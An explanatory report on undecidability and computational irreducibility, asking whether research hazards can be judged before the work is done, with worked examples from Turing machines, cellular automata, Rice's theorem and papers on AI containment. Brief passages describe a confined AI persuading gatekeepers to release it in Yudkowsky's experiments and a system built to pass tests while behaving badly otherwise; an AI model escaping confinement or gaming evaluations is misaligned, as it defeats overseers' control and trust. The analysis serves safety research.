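# Undecidability and computational irreducibility as limits on predicting what research will find

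## The claim and the concepts it rests on

Undecidability and computational irreducibility are ideas from the theory of computation about limits on prediction. A yes-or-no question about infinitely many cases is undecidable when no single program answers it correctly for all of them. Alan Turing proved a result of this kind in 1936. A process is computationally irreducible when finding its outcome takes at least as much computation as running it. The term comes from the physicist and software designer Stephen Wolfram, who in *A New Kind of Science* (2002) dates the idea to his work in the early 1980s. Both ideas were first applied to programs and simple rule-following systems, and some people have since applied them to science itself. They argue that certain research resembles a program whose outcome nobody can predict, so the only way to learn what it leads to, including any harm, is to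 carry it out.

In this report, a *research direction* is a line of inquiry that people could pursue or leave alone, such as a class of experiments or a kind of system to build. Its *yield* is everything it produces, including findings, methods and new capabilities. Its *hazard* is the part of the yield that could cause serious harm.

### The claim and what hangs on it

In its strongest plausible form, the claim is that people can learn the hazard of some research directions only by pursuing them, so assessing those directions beforehand is impossible in principle, meaning that more money, better assessors or faster computers would not help. Because the claim covers only some directions, a defender can grant that most are easy to judge and still hold that no reliable test separates the easy ones from the rest.

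The argument is an analogy. Research proceeds in steps, and each step depends on the results of earlier ones. Some other processes also proceed in steps, and nobody can predict where they end up without going through them, even when the rules are short and completely known. Research is surely no simpler than those processes, so some research has outcomes that nobody can know without doing the work.

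In *Towards a Theory of Bugs* (2026), Wolfram states the premise for programs in a very strong form: where irreducibility is present, "nothing short of explicitly running a computation will determine what will happen". Duraisamy (2025), in *Active Inference AI Systems for Scientific Discovery*, combines irreducibility with Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which show that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some truths unproved. Duraisamy infers that no purely computational system can discover all truths about nature, and that discovery therefore needs experiment. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a survey of possible routes from human-level AI to superintelligence, suggests more narrowly that, for many problems, the only way to learn how good an approximate solution can be, and how much computing it takes, may be to find the approximations and run them. Uricchio and Scagliola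 (2026), in *Governing the Rule Space*, apply irreducibility to the regulation of quantum technologies, but they adopt it conditionally and say that no one has demonstrated it for legal systems. Each of these works supplies part of the claim about hazards, but none states it in full.

The claim matters in practice for rules that require someone to judge a hazard before the work begins. If it is true, that judgment is impossible in some cases, and whoever applies the rule must ban or permit the work without knowing whether it is dangerous. Banning all such work would stop harmless projects along with dangerous ones, and permitting it all would allow both.

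The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky attacked the blind ban in a letter to *American Scientist* dated April 1979, just after the Three Mile Island nuclear accident. In *Trial Without Error*, Wildavsky (1979) opposed the demand for a guarantee against error before any trial. He argued that if people must know how a thing will turn out before they do it, "you can't do anything new at all", and that the steam engine would never have met this requirement. Some cases from medicine support him. For example, doctors learned of some blood groups only by giving transfusions.

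Trial and error, however, works only if somebody survives the error in a state to learn from it. In the letter, Wildavsky recommends a middle course of guarding against the most likely or most dangerous evils and keeping enough variety and spare resources to recover from the others. Anyone who takes this course assumes that foresight is at least partly possible, because they have to rank evils by likelihood.

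### Programs and Turing machines

A program is a finite list of instructions that a machine can follow without judgement. To reason about all programs at once, Turing described a simple machine. It has an unlimited tape of cells, each holding a symbol, and a head that sits on one cell at a time. The machine is in one of a finite number of internal states at each step. For each combination of state and symbol under the head, a table of rules gives the symbol to write, the direction to move and the state to enter.

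A Turing machine can add one to a binary number with two rules. The head starts on the rightmost digit. If it reads a 1, it writes 0 and moves left; if it reads a 0, it writes 1 and stops. On the tape 1011 (eleven), the head changes two 1s to 0s, then changes the next digit from 0 to 1 and stops, leaving 1100 (twelve).

Even machines this small can surprise people. Wolfram shows a machine with three states and two symbols that also seems to add 1. It does so for every input below 7, but given 7 it returns 9. It also fails at 15, 23 and every later input whose binary form ends in 111, because the head makes extra moves on its way back and writes wrong digits.

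Turing machines are primitive devices, but their limits matter more widely because of what is now called Turing's thesis. According to Tamburrini's *Turing machines* (1998), Turing argued that a Turing machine can calculate anything that a mechanical, stepwise procedure can. If he was right, a proof that no Turing machine can do some task also proves that no computing agent can do it by following such a procedure.

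Some Turing machines are *universal*, meaning they can carry out any computation given the right input. This works because a program can be treated as data. In the lecture notes *Turing and Turing Machines*, DeLancey writes a program and its data as one string of 0s and 1s and feeds the string to a universal machine, which then does what the program would have done with that data. A laptop can run software its makers never saw for the same reason. Wolfram points out that all universal systems can carry out the same range of computations, whether they are Turing machines, cellular automata or something else.

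### An elementary cellular automaton

A cellular automaton is a row or grid of cells, each updated in steps by a fixed rule from its own state and its neighbours' states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cellular Automata* starts with the simplest sort, a single row in which each cell is either on or off. In an *elementary* cellular automaton a cell looks only at itself and at its immediate left and right neighbours. Three cells with two states each can form eight patterns, so a rule is just a list of eight answers, and there are 256 possible lists. This one is Rule 110:

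| Left neighbour, cell, right neighbour | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New state of the cell | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

(The name is the bottom line, 01101110, read as a binary number.) Starting from one cell that is on, with every cell beyond the edges off, three updates give:

| Row | Cells |
| --- | --- |
| Start | 0 0 0 0 0 1 0 |
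| After one update | 0 0 0 0 1 1 0 |
| After two updates | 0 0 0 1 1 1 0 |
| After three updates | 0 0 1 1 0 1 0 |

The last row has a gap because the cell above it and both of that cell's neighbours were on, and the table gives 0 for the pattern 111. Every later row follows in the same way, and the updating is simple enough to do by hand. Yet Rule 110 is universal, which means that with a suitable repeating background and the right starting cells, it can in principle carry out any computation that a laptop can.

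### What "undecidable" means

The *halting problem* is the question of whether a given program, on a given input, ever stops. Running the program will confirm that it stops if it does, but no amount of waiting can confirm that it never will. Wolfram gives the example of a system that repeatedly rewrites a short string of symbols by fixed rules. The string showed no sign of settling after 100,000 steps, but the process stopped at step 137,356,329.

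The halting problem is undecidable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* describes the question Turing set out to settle, which was whether a procedure could decide every statement of first-order logic, a standard formal language for reasoning. No such procedure exists. Rice's theorem extends undecidability to practically every question about what a program computes.

Undecidability applies to a whole infinite family of cases, never to one member of it. A particular program either stops or does not, and people can often prove which. They can often prove other properties of a particular program too. For example, Wolfram's essay includes a finite proof, from a few axioms and mathematical induction, that a certain two-state Turing machine correctly adds one to every number, without anyone having to run it on all of them.

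### Four readings of "knowable only by pursuing it"

People who say that a hazard can be known only by pursuing the research may mean any of four things, and they can easily switch from one meaning to another within a single argument.

1. *No general method.* No single method judges every direction. Mushroom pickers live with this. No kitchen test sorts edible from poisonous across all species, but an experienced picker recognises a death cap without eating it.

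2. *No shortcut.* No method is cheaper than doing the work. Anyone who wants the exact total of forty unrelated prices on a till receipt has to take in all forty. The shopper can still do the sum before paying, so the answer is available in advance, at full price.

3. *No judgement of this case.* Nobody can judge this particular direction beforehand. Looking at a match does not settle whether it will light, and striking it uses it up. The buyer does know that nearly all the matches in the box will light.

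4. *No useful odds.* Nobody can give even a helpful probability. Imagine parents in 1960 trying to say how likely their newborn was to be a web designer at fifty. They could not have put odds on the job, because nobody had thought of it.

Wolfram (2003), in *Stephen Wolfram Q&A*, illustrates the no-shortcut reading by contrasting the Earth's orbit with an irreducible system. A formula can give the Earth's position a million years from now without following a million orbits. An irreducible system has no such formula, so the only way to learn the state of a distant cell is to work through every step.

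The no-odds reading is the most demanding of the four, and everyday examples of it are hard to find because people nearly always have some comparable case to go on. The nearest thing to it in writing on technological risk is the complaint that the list of possible harms is incomplete. *Dark Speculation* (2025) argues that nobody can list all the relevant events for advanced AI, because many potential harms have neither happened nor been seriously imagined, but it still proposes a way to evaluate those harms.

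The choice between banning and permitting depends heavily on which reading is meant. An insurer doesn't know whether a given house will burn down this year, but can estimate the odds well enough to price a policy. An assessor with similar odds would be uncertain but would still have information to base a decision on. *From AGI to ASI* similarly qualifies its remark about approximations that people may have to find and run. It notes that researchers have often predicted the performance of large AI models remarkably well by extending curves fitted to smaller ones, though the method has failed in other settings.

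### Three sources of ignorance

A person can fail to foresee an outcome for three different reasons, and Rule 110 illustrates all of them. Someone who sees the rows above without the rule table lacks the rules. Someone who has the table but not the first row lacks the starting conditions. Someone who has both and is asked for the state of one cell in row one billion has all the information needed but has not worked out the consequences.

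Wolfram separates the three similarly. According to Wolfram, traditional science assumed that prediction would be fairly easy once scientists had found the rules. Chaos theory drew attention to the starting conditions, since in a chaotic system a tiny error in measuring them can grow until it spoils the forecast. Irreducibility means that even complete information may still leave an enormous amount of computing to do. *Can AI Solve Science?* (2024) makes the same distinction between finding the rules and learning what they imply.

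For most of history, people who reached the limits of prediction blamed their models or their measurements. One exception was Isaac Newton, whom Wolfram quotes as saying in 1684 that to capture the motions of many mutually attracting planets in easily calculated laws "exceeds, if I am not mistaken, the force of any human mind". But when people asked in the 1950s and 1960s whether computers could forecast the weather faster than it happened, they usually blamed rough equations or poor initial data for the difficulty.

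The formal results concern only consequences that have not yet been worked out. An undecidability theorem starts from programs written out in full, and Wolfram's irreducibility starts from a known rule and a known first row. A toxicologist with a new compound does not have all the rules by which a body handles it, or a complete description of the bodies that will be exposed to it. If she cannot predict what the compound will do, this missing information may be part of the reason, and no theorem about programs bears on that part.

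### Running, simulating and pursuing

The word "pursuing" also covers more than one activity. Running a process means letting the process itself go through its steps. Simulating it means having another system work through a description of those steps, exactly or roughly. Pursuing a research direction means that people do the work in the world, such as building equipment and growing cultures, and end up with materials and skills as well as the answer.

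Simulating a program is almost the same as running it. A copy on an isolated computer goes through the same steps as the original, and its effects can be confined to that computer. Wolfram writes that one can always, in principle, find out how a system behaves by running an experiment and watching. For a one-dimensional cellular automaton, this takes only time.

*From AGI to ASI* describes the idea that a Turing machine could simulate every physical process as a widely accepted but disputed conjecture. The physicist Roger Penrose, for example, has proposed that understanding consciousness may require physics that no machine can compute. Simulation is even more limited in practice. The same survey lists weather, living organisms, economies and societies as systems that may be impractical to simulate at the necessary precision, and experiments on them have to run at the speed of the real world.

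Research can also be pursued at different scales, from a sealed test to a field trial to general release. The OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation, relies on this when it treats precaution as a way of managing the introduction of an innovation. Regulators should update the rules as people learn from experiments and gradual scaling-up. A chemist who sees a new compound kill cells in a dish has, in one sense, learned of its toxicity only by pursuing the work, but she has learned of it before any patient swallowed the compound.

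## What the undecidability theorems prove about judging a program in advance

People who draw conclusions about research from results about programs rely mostly on two theorems, Turing's result about halting and a generalisation of it that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. Both have short proofs, and the details of those proofs determine which of the four readings the theorems support.

The judging procedure in these proofs is given the full text of the program and may take any finite amount of time to answer.

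### Why no program decides halting

Suppose someone offers a halting checker, C. It takes the text of any program together with an input, always finishes, and always answers correctly whether that program stops on that input. Anyone who has C can use it as a part in a new program, G:

```
G(text of a program n):
    ask C whether n stops when its input is its own text
    if C answers "it stops", loop forever
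    if C answers "it never stops", stop
```

When G is given its own text as input, it uses C to check whether this same run will stop. If C outputs "stops," G loops forever, and if C outputs "never stops," G stops at once. C always gives one of these two outputs, and both are wrong, so no such checker can exist.

The same thing happens to real, imperfect checkers. Suppose C runs a program for a million steps, then outputs "it stops" if the program has stopped and "it never stops" otherwise. When G runs this C on G itself, C starts to simulate G. The simulated G first runs C, which alone takes more than a million steps. The simulation therefore reaches its limit, C outputs "it never stops", and G stops. A checker with a much longer limit would be right about this G, but it would fail in the same way on a version of G that runs that checker instead of C.

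Every checker fails on some program, but no single program defeats every checker. Suppose one checker answers "it stops" about everything and another answers "it never stops" about everything. For any program and input, one of the two is right. They are no help in practice, since nobody can tell from their output which to believe, but they show why undecidability cannot be a feature of a single program. If a particular program is impossible to judge, the reason has to be something other than this theorem.

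### Rice's theorem

Rice's theorem extends the result from halting to *semantic* properties, which depend only on what a program computes. Squaring every number is a semantic property, but having fewer than a hundred lines is not, because two programs of different lengths can compute the same thing. No checker can correctly decide for every program whether it has a given semantic property, unless all programs have that property or none do.

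The proof is a reduction, which means it shows that anyone who could solve the new problem could also solve the halting problem. Take squaring as the property. Given any machine M and any input w, write a program R that receives a number and does two things:

```
R(x):
    run M on w and throw away the result
    output x squared
```

Let R be a program that takes a number, runs program M on input w, and then outputs the square of the number. If M stops on w, R squares every number. If M never stops on w, R outputs nothing. So R has the squaring property exactly when M stops on w. Someone with a perfect checker for squaring could therefore decide halting by writing R and submitting its text, without running anything. Since nobody can decide halting, there is no perfect checker for squaring.

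The same argument works for semantic properties other than squaring. If an endlessly looping program lacks the property, the last line of R can be replaced with any program that has it. If the looping program has the property, as it does with "never outputs a 7", the last line should be a program without it, and a verdict that R has the property then means that M never stops.

Again, somebody first fixes a property and a checker, and only then can we find a program that the checker gets wrong. This order is easy to overlook. *Why Machines Can't Be Moral* (2024) concludes from the halting problem that digital computers are "inherently incapable of predicting the outcome of their algorithms before executing them". That would be true if it meant that no single method can predict the outcome of every program, but it is false of many individual programs. A computer can easily establish in advance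 that a one-line program that prints a greeting will print it and stop.

A related mistake appeared in an internet forum post about free will. Byrnes (2024), in *[Intuitive self-models] 3. The Active Self*, originally treated Rice's theorem as another name for computational irreducibility, and described it as the claim that for most algorithms the only way to be certain what they will do is to run them. A commenter with a doctorate in programming languages objected that the theorem has nothing to do with most algorithms. Compilers, which translate code into machine instructions, routinely work out parts of a program without running them.

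The reader's example was a real mouse called Crumbs and the question of whether it would walk into a humane trap. Rice's theorem guarantees that any mouse-predicting program will fail on something, but it doesn't show that the program will fail on Crumbs. The proof constructs a case that consults the predictor and does the opposite, whereas Crumbs had never seen the predictor. People also wanted to know what Crumbs would do that day, not over an infinite future.

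Byrnes conceded the point and removed the theorem. The post now cites irreducibility in a footnote, where Byrnes adds that confident probabilistic predictions are still possible, for instance that the reader will not choose to stab themselves in the eye with a pen. The objector was right about the logic, and also agreed that there is probably no magic shortcut for predicting complex algorithms such as those in brains. That claim is about how much computation prediction takes, and Rice's theorem is no evidence for it.

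### A theorem about harm

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, applied the halting argument to danger. They imagined a checker that takes any program with its input and decides whether running it would harm humans. To show that no such checker exists, they wrote a program that takes a Turing machine T and an input I:

```
HaltHarm(T, I):
    run T on I
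    harm humans
```

The first line of HaltHarm runs T on I in isolation from the outside world, so it does no harm. The last line stands for some explicit routine that does harm in a finite time. HaltHarm therefore harms people exactly when T halts on I, so a perfect harm checker would solve the halting problem.

The argument is simple and correct, and it depends on almost no ethical assumptions. Even if everyone agreed on what counts as harm and defined it precisely, no program could apply the definition correctly to all programs.

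Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that nobody can contain a superintelligence, a machine that far surpasses the best human minds. Their conclusion depends on a strict sense of "contain", in which the controller must block the machine whenever it would do harm and let it run whenever it would not. The theorem excludes only a controller that never errs in either direction. A weaker kind of containment is trivially possible, because a controller that blocks everything lets no harm through.

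To apply a result about all programs to a single machine, *Superintelligence cannot be contained* also assumes that a superintelligence must be able to run any program on any input, so that judging it amounts to judging every program. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, disputes this step. Engineers want to know about particular programs, and they reason successfully about those every day. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but particular theorems, such as Pythagoras', can still be proved. Designers could also build a very capable machine that does not run arbitrary programs. Turing remarked that a person with pencil, paper and enough discipline can carry out any computation, but nobody concludes from this that people are unpredictable in principle.

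CSER has the stronger argument, though it concedes that complex programs may still be unpredictable in practice and may have dangerous side effects. The assumption about running any program also supports a weaker conclusion than it seems to. A laptop can run any program, including malicious ones, so it is easy to establish that some file could make it do damage. But no method can correctly sort every possible file into harmful and harmless.

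### Properties that depend on how a machine works

Alfonseca and colleagues also claimed that people might not even know when a superintelligence had arrived. They argued that displaying superintelligence is a property of programs like any other, so Rice's theorem makes it undecidable.

Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, objects that Rice's theorem covers only semantic traits. Fox calls any set of machines a *trait*. A trait is semantic if, whenever it includes one machine, it also includes every other machine that computes the same function, and syntactic otherwise. Having exactly twelve states is a syntactic trait, which anyone can check by counting the states.

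Traits that involve speed are syntactic too. Programmers can slow a machine down by adding useless loops without changing its outputs, so for any time limit, there are machines that compute the same function but miss the limit. Fox thinks intelligence requires some speed, and imagines a version of ChatGPT that took a year to answer each question. Even if its answers were impressive, people would probably consider it less intelligent. If intelligence does require speed, Rice's theorem does not show that recognising it is undecidable.

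It doesn't show that recognising intelligence is decidable either, and Fox leaves the question open. A trait can fall outside Rice's theorem and still be undecidable. One example is "has an even number of states and stops on every input", which is syntactic because it depends on the number of states. Rice's theorem shows that no program can decide whether any given machine stops on every input, but a checker for this trait could be used to do so, by first adding an idle state to any machine with an odd number of states.

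Fox's objection does not affect the theorem about harm. He grants that containment is semantic and undecidable if it means only that a machine's outputs do no harm. He avoids the conclusion by also requiring that the machine not leak dangerous information while it works, for example by writing a secret on its tape and then erasing it. This requirement is reasonable, but it changes the question. The HaltHarm proof also does not use Rice's theorem, since it reduces the halting problem directly to the problem of deciding harm.

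Fox suspects that containment in this wider sense is undecidable after all. Part of his evidence is five experiments in which the AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky played a confined AI. In three of them, he persuaded the human gatekeeper to release it. Those results concern how easily gatekeepers can be persuaded and have no bearing on decidability.

### Programs that rewrite themselves

A fixed program may seem a poor model for research, where each result changes what people do next. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, considers systems that modify themselves and concludes that a system can be given a lasting certification of safety only if it has stopped changing what it computes. This conclusion is much stronger than those of the theorems above.

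The part about fixed systems is consistent with Rice's theorem. No algorithm can certify every program infallibly, completely and with a reasonable amount of computation. Gumbau Mezquita grants that exhaustive search can in principle check any one finite system, but uses Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem to show that no algorithm can do the same for all finite systems at once.

For changing systems, the paper introduces a rule that turns each program into its successor. It proves, under mild conditions on the rule, that no algorithm can decide for every program whether its successor will have the same safety status. The proof correctly applies Rice's theorem to the property "keeps its safety status under this rule".

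The stronger conclusion does not follow from it, as a small example shows. Suppose "safe" means "stops on every input", and the rule chooses a program's successor by looking at the program's output for input 0. If that output is even, the successor adds 2 to each of the program's outputs. If it is odd, or if there is no output, the successor loops forever. This rule meets the paper's conditions because it depends only on what a program computes, turns some safe programs into unsafe ones, and never turns the program that always loops into a safe one.

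If the starting program outputs 0 whatever its input, its successors output 2, then 4, then 6, and so on. Every one of them is safe, and no two compute the same function. Anyone can prove this by induction before the first step, because adding 2 to an even number gives an even number. So somebody can permanently certify this system's safety in advance, even though it never stops changing. Gumbau Mezquita proved a result about all starting programs together and then applied it to each sequence separately, which is the same confusion as before.

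Gumbau Mezquita argues that a second intelligent system capable enough to oversee the first would itself be too general to certify, and so would a third that oversaw the second. But an overseer does not have to predict everything the system might do. It can reject any change that arrives without a proof of safety, and a simple program can check a finished proof even when finding it was hard. Such an overseer will reject some safe changes that have no proof, and Gumbau Mezquita counts schemes of this sort among the sacrifices that safety demands. That is fair, but the system can still make changes that are proven safe.

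### Confirming danger and confirming safety

So far a checker has had to answer both yes and no, but many undecidable questions become easier if it has to give only one of those answers. A property is *confirmable* if some procedure eventually detects it in every program that has it, though the procedure may run forever on programs that don't. Halting is confirmable because one can run the program and wait for it to stop. Running forever is not confirmable, because if it were, one could decide halting by alternating steps of the two procedures until one of them detects its property.

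*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) builds on this asymmetry. It describes a gatekeeper who reads programs and must decide which ones may run. One rule forbids any program to perform a certain operation, called "opening the safe." The gatekeeper can confirm every violation by simulating the program until the safe opens, but no procedure can confirm every program that obeys the rule. Consider a program that simulates machine M on input w and then opens the safe if M stops. It obeys the rule exactly when M runs forever on w, and no procedure can confirm every case in which a machine runs forever.

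Pérez-Acle also considers two rules that are even harder to check in advance. One is confidentiality, which requires a program to publish the same report whichever of two secrets it holds. The other requires that every request eventually get an answer.

| Rule | Can finite evidence confirm every violation? | Can finite evidence confirm every case of compliance? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Never open the safe | Yes | No |
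| Publish the same report for either secret | No | No |
| Eventually answer every request | No | No |

If a rule requires a program to answer every request, the gatekeeper can never prove that a request will go unanswered, because the answer could still come. The gatekeeper can't prove compliance either, because there are always more requests. Pérez-Acle proves that, for rules about visible behaviour, evidence can confirm compliance or violation exactly when a finite record of events settles it. The paper therefore advises people who write rules to require a visible act where they can ("publish a signed statement before doing anything else"), because nothing a program does after performing the act can undo its compliance.

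Pérez-Acle gives the example of Goldbach's conjecture, which states that every even number from 4 upwards is the sum of two primes. A short program can check 4, 6, 8 and so on, and open a safe if it finds an even number that is not the sum of two primes. The safe will stay closed if and only if the conjecture is true. Pérez-Acle describes the conjecture as open, with no known counterexample below 4 × 10^18.

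The program is only a few lines long and anyone can follow it, but nobody can certify it until somebody proves the conjecture. Pérez-Acle ran it for up to a million steps, checking every even number up to 2,000,004, and it passed. A companion program that looks for a square of at least one million failed at step 1,001, so the test can catch violations that occur within the steps it runs.

The Goldbach program is a poor example of a danger that can be known only by pursuing it, although it is the most tempting one. Running the program can establish that it is dangerous. But if the conjecture is true, no run, however long, will show that the program is safe, because there are always more numbers to check. Only reasoning can show that, and a mathematician who proved the conjecture would know the program was safe without running it.

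Testing has a similar weakness when the tester looks only at outputs. Gumbau Mezquita proves that for any finite set of test inputs, someone can build a system that behaves well on those inputs and badly on all others, and can build a new version that does the same however many times the tests are expanded. A tester allowed to read the program's code would have a good chance of noticing the instruction that treats the tested inputs differently.

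### Restrictions that make checking possible

The theorems assume that programs can run for unlimited time with unlimited memory, and that a checker must classify all of them. Dropping any of these assumptions changes the result.

If a program has a time limit of, say, a million steps, a checker can simulate all of them to find out whether the program opens the safe. Irreducibility concerns whether the checker could find out any faster. Ethereum, the cryptocurrency network, sets a fixed limit of this kind on the computation in each transaction.

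Finite memory also makes the question decidable. A machine with m bits of memory and no further input has at most 2^m states. After more than 2^m steps, it has been in some state twice, and from then on it will repeat itself forever. Running it for that long therefore shows everything it will ever do. Pérez-Acle exactly classified every three-state machine of a simple kind and found that 1,850 of them never perform the forbidden operation and 894 do. But a machine with a hundred bits can have about 10^30 states, and going through them at a billion steps a second would take about 40 trillion years.

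A third restriction is to build only programs that are certain to stop. Melo, Máximo and colleagues proposed this for AI systems in a 2024 preprint, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, which was published in 2025 as *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*. In the published version, they accept that no method can decide for an arbitrary AI model whether its outputs meet a given standard. They propose to assemble models from a finite set of operations already proved to meet that standard, and to require every model to reach a final state in a finite number of steps.

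Requiring programs to stop helps a checker less than the later title suggests. A program can receive a number n, simulate M on w for n steps, open the safe if M has stopped by then, and stop either way. It keeps the safe closed for every n only if M never stops on w, so no checker can decide the safety of all such programs. Guaranteed stopping makes safety decidable only if the number of possible inputs is also finite, so that a checker can try them all. Pérez-Acle notes that Melo and colleagues study designs with inputs of fixed length.

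Melo and colleagues' other idea, building from proven parts, needs no limit on inputs. If each operation keeps the safe closed, and combining operations cannot open it, then nothing built from those operations can open it. Gumbau Mezquita replies that a guarantee for one finite system does not extend to all finite systems. This is correct but does not address the proposal, because an engineer who builds from proven parts does not need to judge systems built in other ways.

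Pérez-Acle generalizes this point. A gatekeeper can use a checkable list that includes every program the gatekeeper must admit and no program that breaks the rule, without classifying every program. Software engineers already use such lists. The verifier for eBPF, a system for adding small programs to the core of an operating system, admits only programs that it can prove safe. With *proof-carrying code*, the supplier of a program must send a proof with it.

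The drawback is that harmless programs are also rejected. Pérez-Acle tested the crudest possible list on small finite machines, admitting a machine only if the forbidden operation appeared nowhere in its description. The list never admitted an unsafe machine, but it admitted only 71.9% of the safe machines with three states and 47.3% of those with five. It rejected the other safe machines because it was crude, since machines of this size can be classified exactly. For unrestricted programs, rejecting some safe ones is unavoidable.

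### Whether any single program is beyond judgement

All the valid results above show that for each method, there is some program on which it fails. This is the no-general-method reading, and it is proved for programs. None of the theorems identifies a program on which every method fails, so they do not establish that anyone will ever face a particular program that cannot be judged in advance.

Gödel's incompleteness theorem comes closest to showing that a particular program cannot be judged in advance. For any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic, some program runs forever but cannot be proved to do so from those axioms. Gumbau Mezquita infers that some systems will be safe without being provably safe. But which program lacks a proof depends on the axioms. Someone who trusts the axioms has good reason to also accept that they are consistent, and adding this as an axiom makes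 it possible to prove that the program runs forever.

Pérez-Acle's version of this can be built on an ordinary computer. Given any method that certifies programs as safe and never certifies an unsafe one, one can write a program that searches for its own certificate under that method and opens the safe if it finds one. If the method certified this program, the program would open the safe, and the method would have certified something unsafe. So no certificate exists, the search never succeeds, and the safe stays closed. The program is therefore safe, but the method can never certify it. Pérez-Acle built such programs against four simple certifiers, and each program was about 940 characters longer than the certifier it targeted. A reader can still tell from this argument, without running the program, that it is safe, so the program is beyond only the method it was written against.

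The theorems also don't rule out probabilistic judgments about a program. Pérez-Acle notes that randomness doesn't help a checker. If a randomized checker were right with probability at least two thirds on every program, someone could convert it into an ordinary checker that is always right, and no such checker exists. This rules out a guarantee that covers every program, but it still allows a checker that is right on 99% of the programs people actually submit, and an honest estimate of the chance that a given program is dangerous.

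If a program will ever break a prohibition such as "never open the safe", a long enough simulation will show it doing so. A program that no possible method could judge must therefore never open the safe. Similarly, a proof that the standard axioms of arithmetic cannot settle Goldbach's conjecture would show that the conjecture is true, because anybody could verify a counterexample by simple calculation. This is little help to an assessor with a deadline, because the simulation may have to be extremely long. Undecidability implies nothing about whether a quicker method exists.

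## Computational irreducibility: Wolfram's claim and what can be proved of it

Undecidability does not determine how much computation a prediction takes. Anyone can find out whether a program produces a given result within a million steps by running it for a million steps. Wolfram claims that for many processes, no method can predict the outcome with much less computation than running the process itself.

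### The principle behind the claim

Wolfram derives irreducibility from a broader idea, the Principle of Computational Equivalence. He treats every process, whether in a row of cells, a hurricane or a brain, as a computation that turns an input into an output. According to the principle, which he restated fifteen years after *A New Kind of Science*, all but the very simplest of these computations are equally sophisticated.

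Irreducibility then seems to follow, because a predictor that finishes before a system does would need some computational advantage over it. If a simple cellular automaton is already doing something as sophisticated as a brain or the whole of mathematics, no predictor has that advantage, and the only way to find out what the automaton will do is to trace its steps.

The principle is a conjecture. "It might not be true," Wolfram writes, and a hurricane might be doing something more sophisticated than a row of cells. *Setting the Demons Loose* (Tabatabaei Ghomi, 2022), a philosophical critique of irreducibility, identifies the part of the principle that matters most here, the claim that any process that does not settle into a constant or repeating pattern is universal. People have proved universality for only a few cellular automata, and extending the claim to natural processes requires a further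 assumption.

The step from equal sophistication to "no shortcut" is also unproved. Universal systems can all compute the same things given enough time, but this leaves open how fast they do it. A universal machine can also run a program that has a shortcut. For example, it could add up the numbers from 1 to a million one at a time, although the formula n(n+1)/2 gives the total in three operations.

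Taken literally, the claim that predicting a process takes as much computation as running it is false of nearly every long computation. Zwirn and Delahaye (2011), in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, cite a standard theorem that for any Turing machine there is a more elaborate one that does the same job in a tenth of the steps, or a hundredth, plus the time to read the input. The claim has a chance of being true only if it is about growth. It would then say that, as people look further ahead, no method improves on running the process by more than a constant factor.

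### A complicated pattern with a shortcut

Rule 90 is an elementary cellular automaton in which a cell turns on exactly when one of its two neighbours was on and the other was off. Starting from a single cell, it gives:

| Row | Cells |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 0 0 0 1 0 0 0 0 |
| 1 | 0 0 0 1 0 1 0 0 0 |
| 2 | 0 0 1 0 0 0 1 0 0 |
| 3 | 0 1 0 1 0 1 0 1 0 |
| 4 | 1 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 1 |

After a few hundred rows this becomes an intricate nest of triangles within triangles. But it is also a picture of Pascal's triangle, in which each number is the sum of the two above it. A sum is odd exactly when one of the two numbers is odd and the other even, which is Rule 90 in different words. So the cells that are on mark the odd numbers in the triangle. Row 4 of the triangle is 1, 4, 6, 4, 1, and only its ends are odd. (The cells between neighbouring entries are always off.)

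If the rows and entries of Pascal's triangle are numbered from 0 and the numbers are written in binary, entry k of row n is odd exactly when n has a 1 everywhere that k has a 1. In row 13 (1101), entry 5 (0101) is odd (1,287) because both of its 1s match 1s in 13. Entry 6 (0110) is even (1,716) because it has a 1 where 13 has a 0. Testing an entry in row one million means comparing twenty pairs of digits, while running Rule 90 that far takes about a trillion cell updates.

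The shortcut exists because Rule 90's patterns can be combined. To find what two starting cells produce together, one can work out each cell's pattern separately, overlay the two patterns, and turn off any cell that is on in both. As a result, a cell's state after four updates depends only on the starting states of the two cells four places away, after eight updates on those of the two cells eight places away, and so on for each power of two.

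Rule 30 looks hardly more complicated. A new cell copies its left neighbour if the cell and its right neighbour were both off, and otherwise takes the opposite state to its left neighbour. *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes* (Wolfram, 2019) gives the rule as a formula in which the new state is the remainder when p + q + r + qr is divided by 2, where p, q and r are the left neighbour, the cell and the right neighbour. Without the product qr, this would be Rule 150, which mathematicians can analyse completely with ordinary algebra. With the product, the pattern from a combined starting row is no longer the sum of the patterns from its parts, and nobody has found another way to skip to later steps.

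How a pattern looks is a poor guide to whether it has a shortcut. Wolfram sorts the 256 elementary rules into four classes by appearance and holds that the random-looking and mixed ones have no shortcut. Tabatabaei Ghomi illustrates the random-looking class with Rule 90, which does have one. Wolfram himself gives another example, the powers of 3 written in base 6. A cellular automaton generates them row by row, and the digits look complicated, but repeated squaring gives a distant row in few multiplications.

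### Where the Rule 30 prizes stand

In 2019 Wolfram offered $30,000 for answers to three questions about the centre column that Rule 30 produces from a single starting cell:

1. Does the column never become periodic?
2. In the long run, are its cells on and off equally often?
3. Does finding the nth cell take at least about n steps of computation?

Research papers from 2026 still leave all three open.

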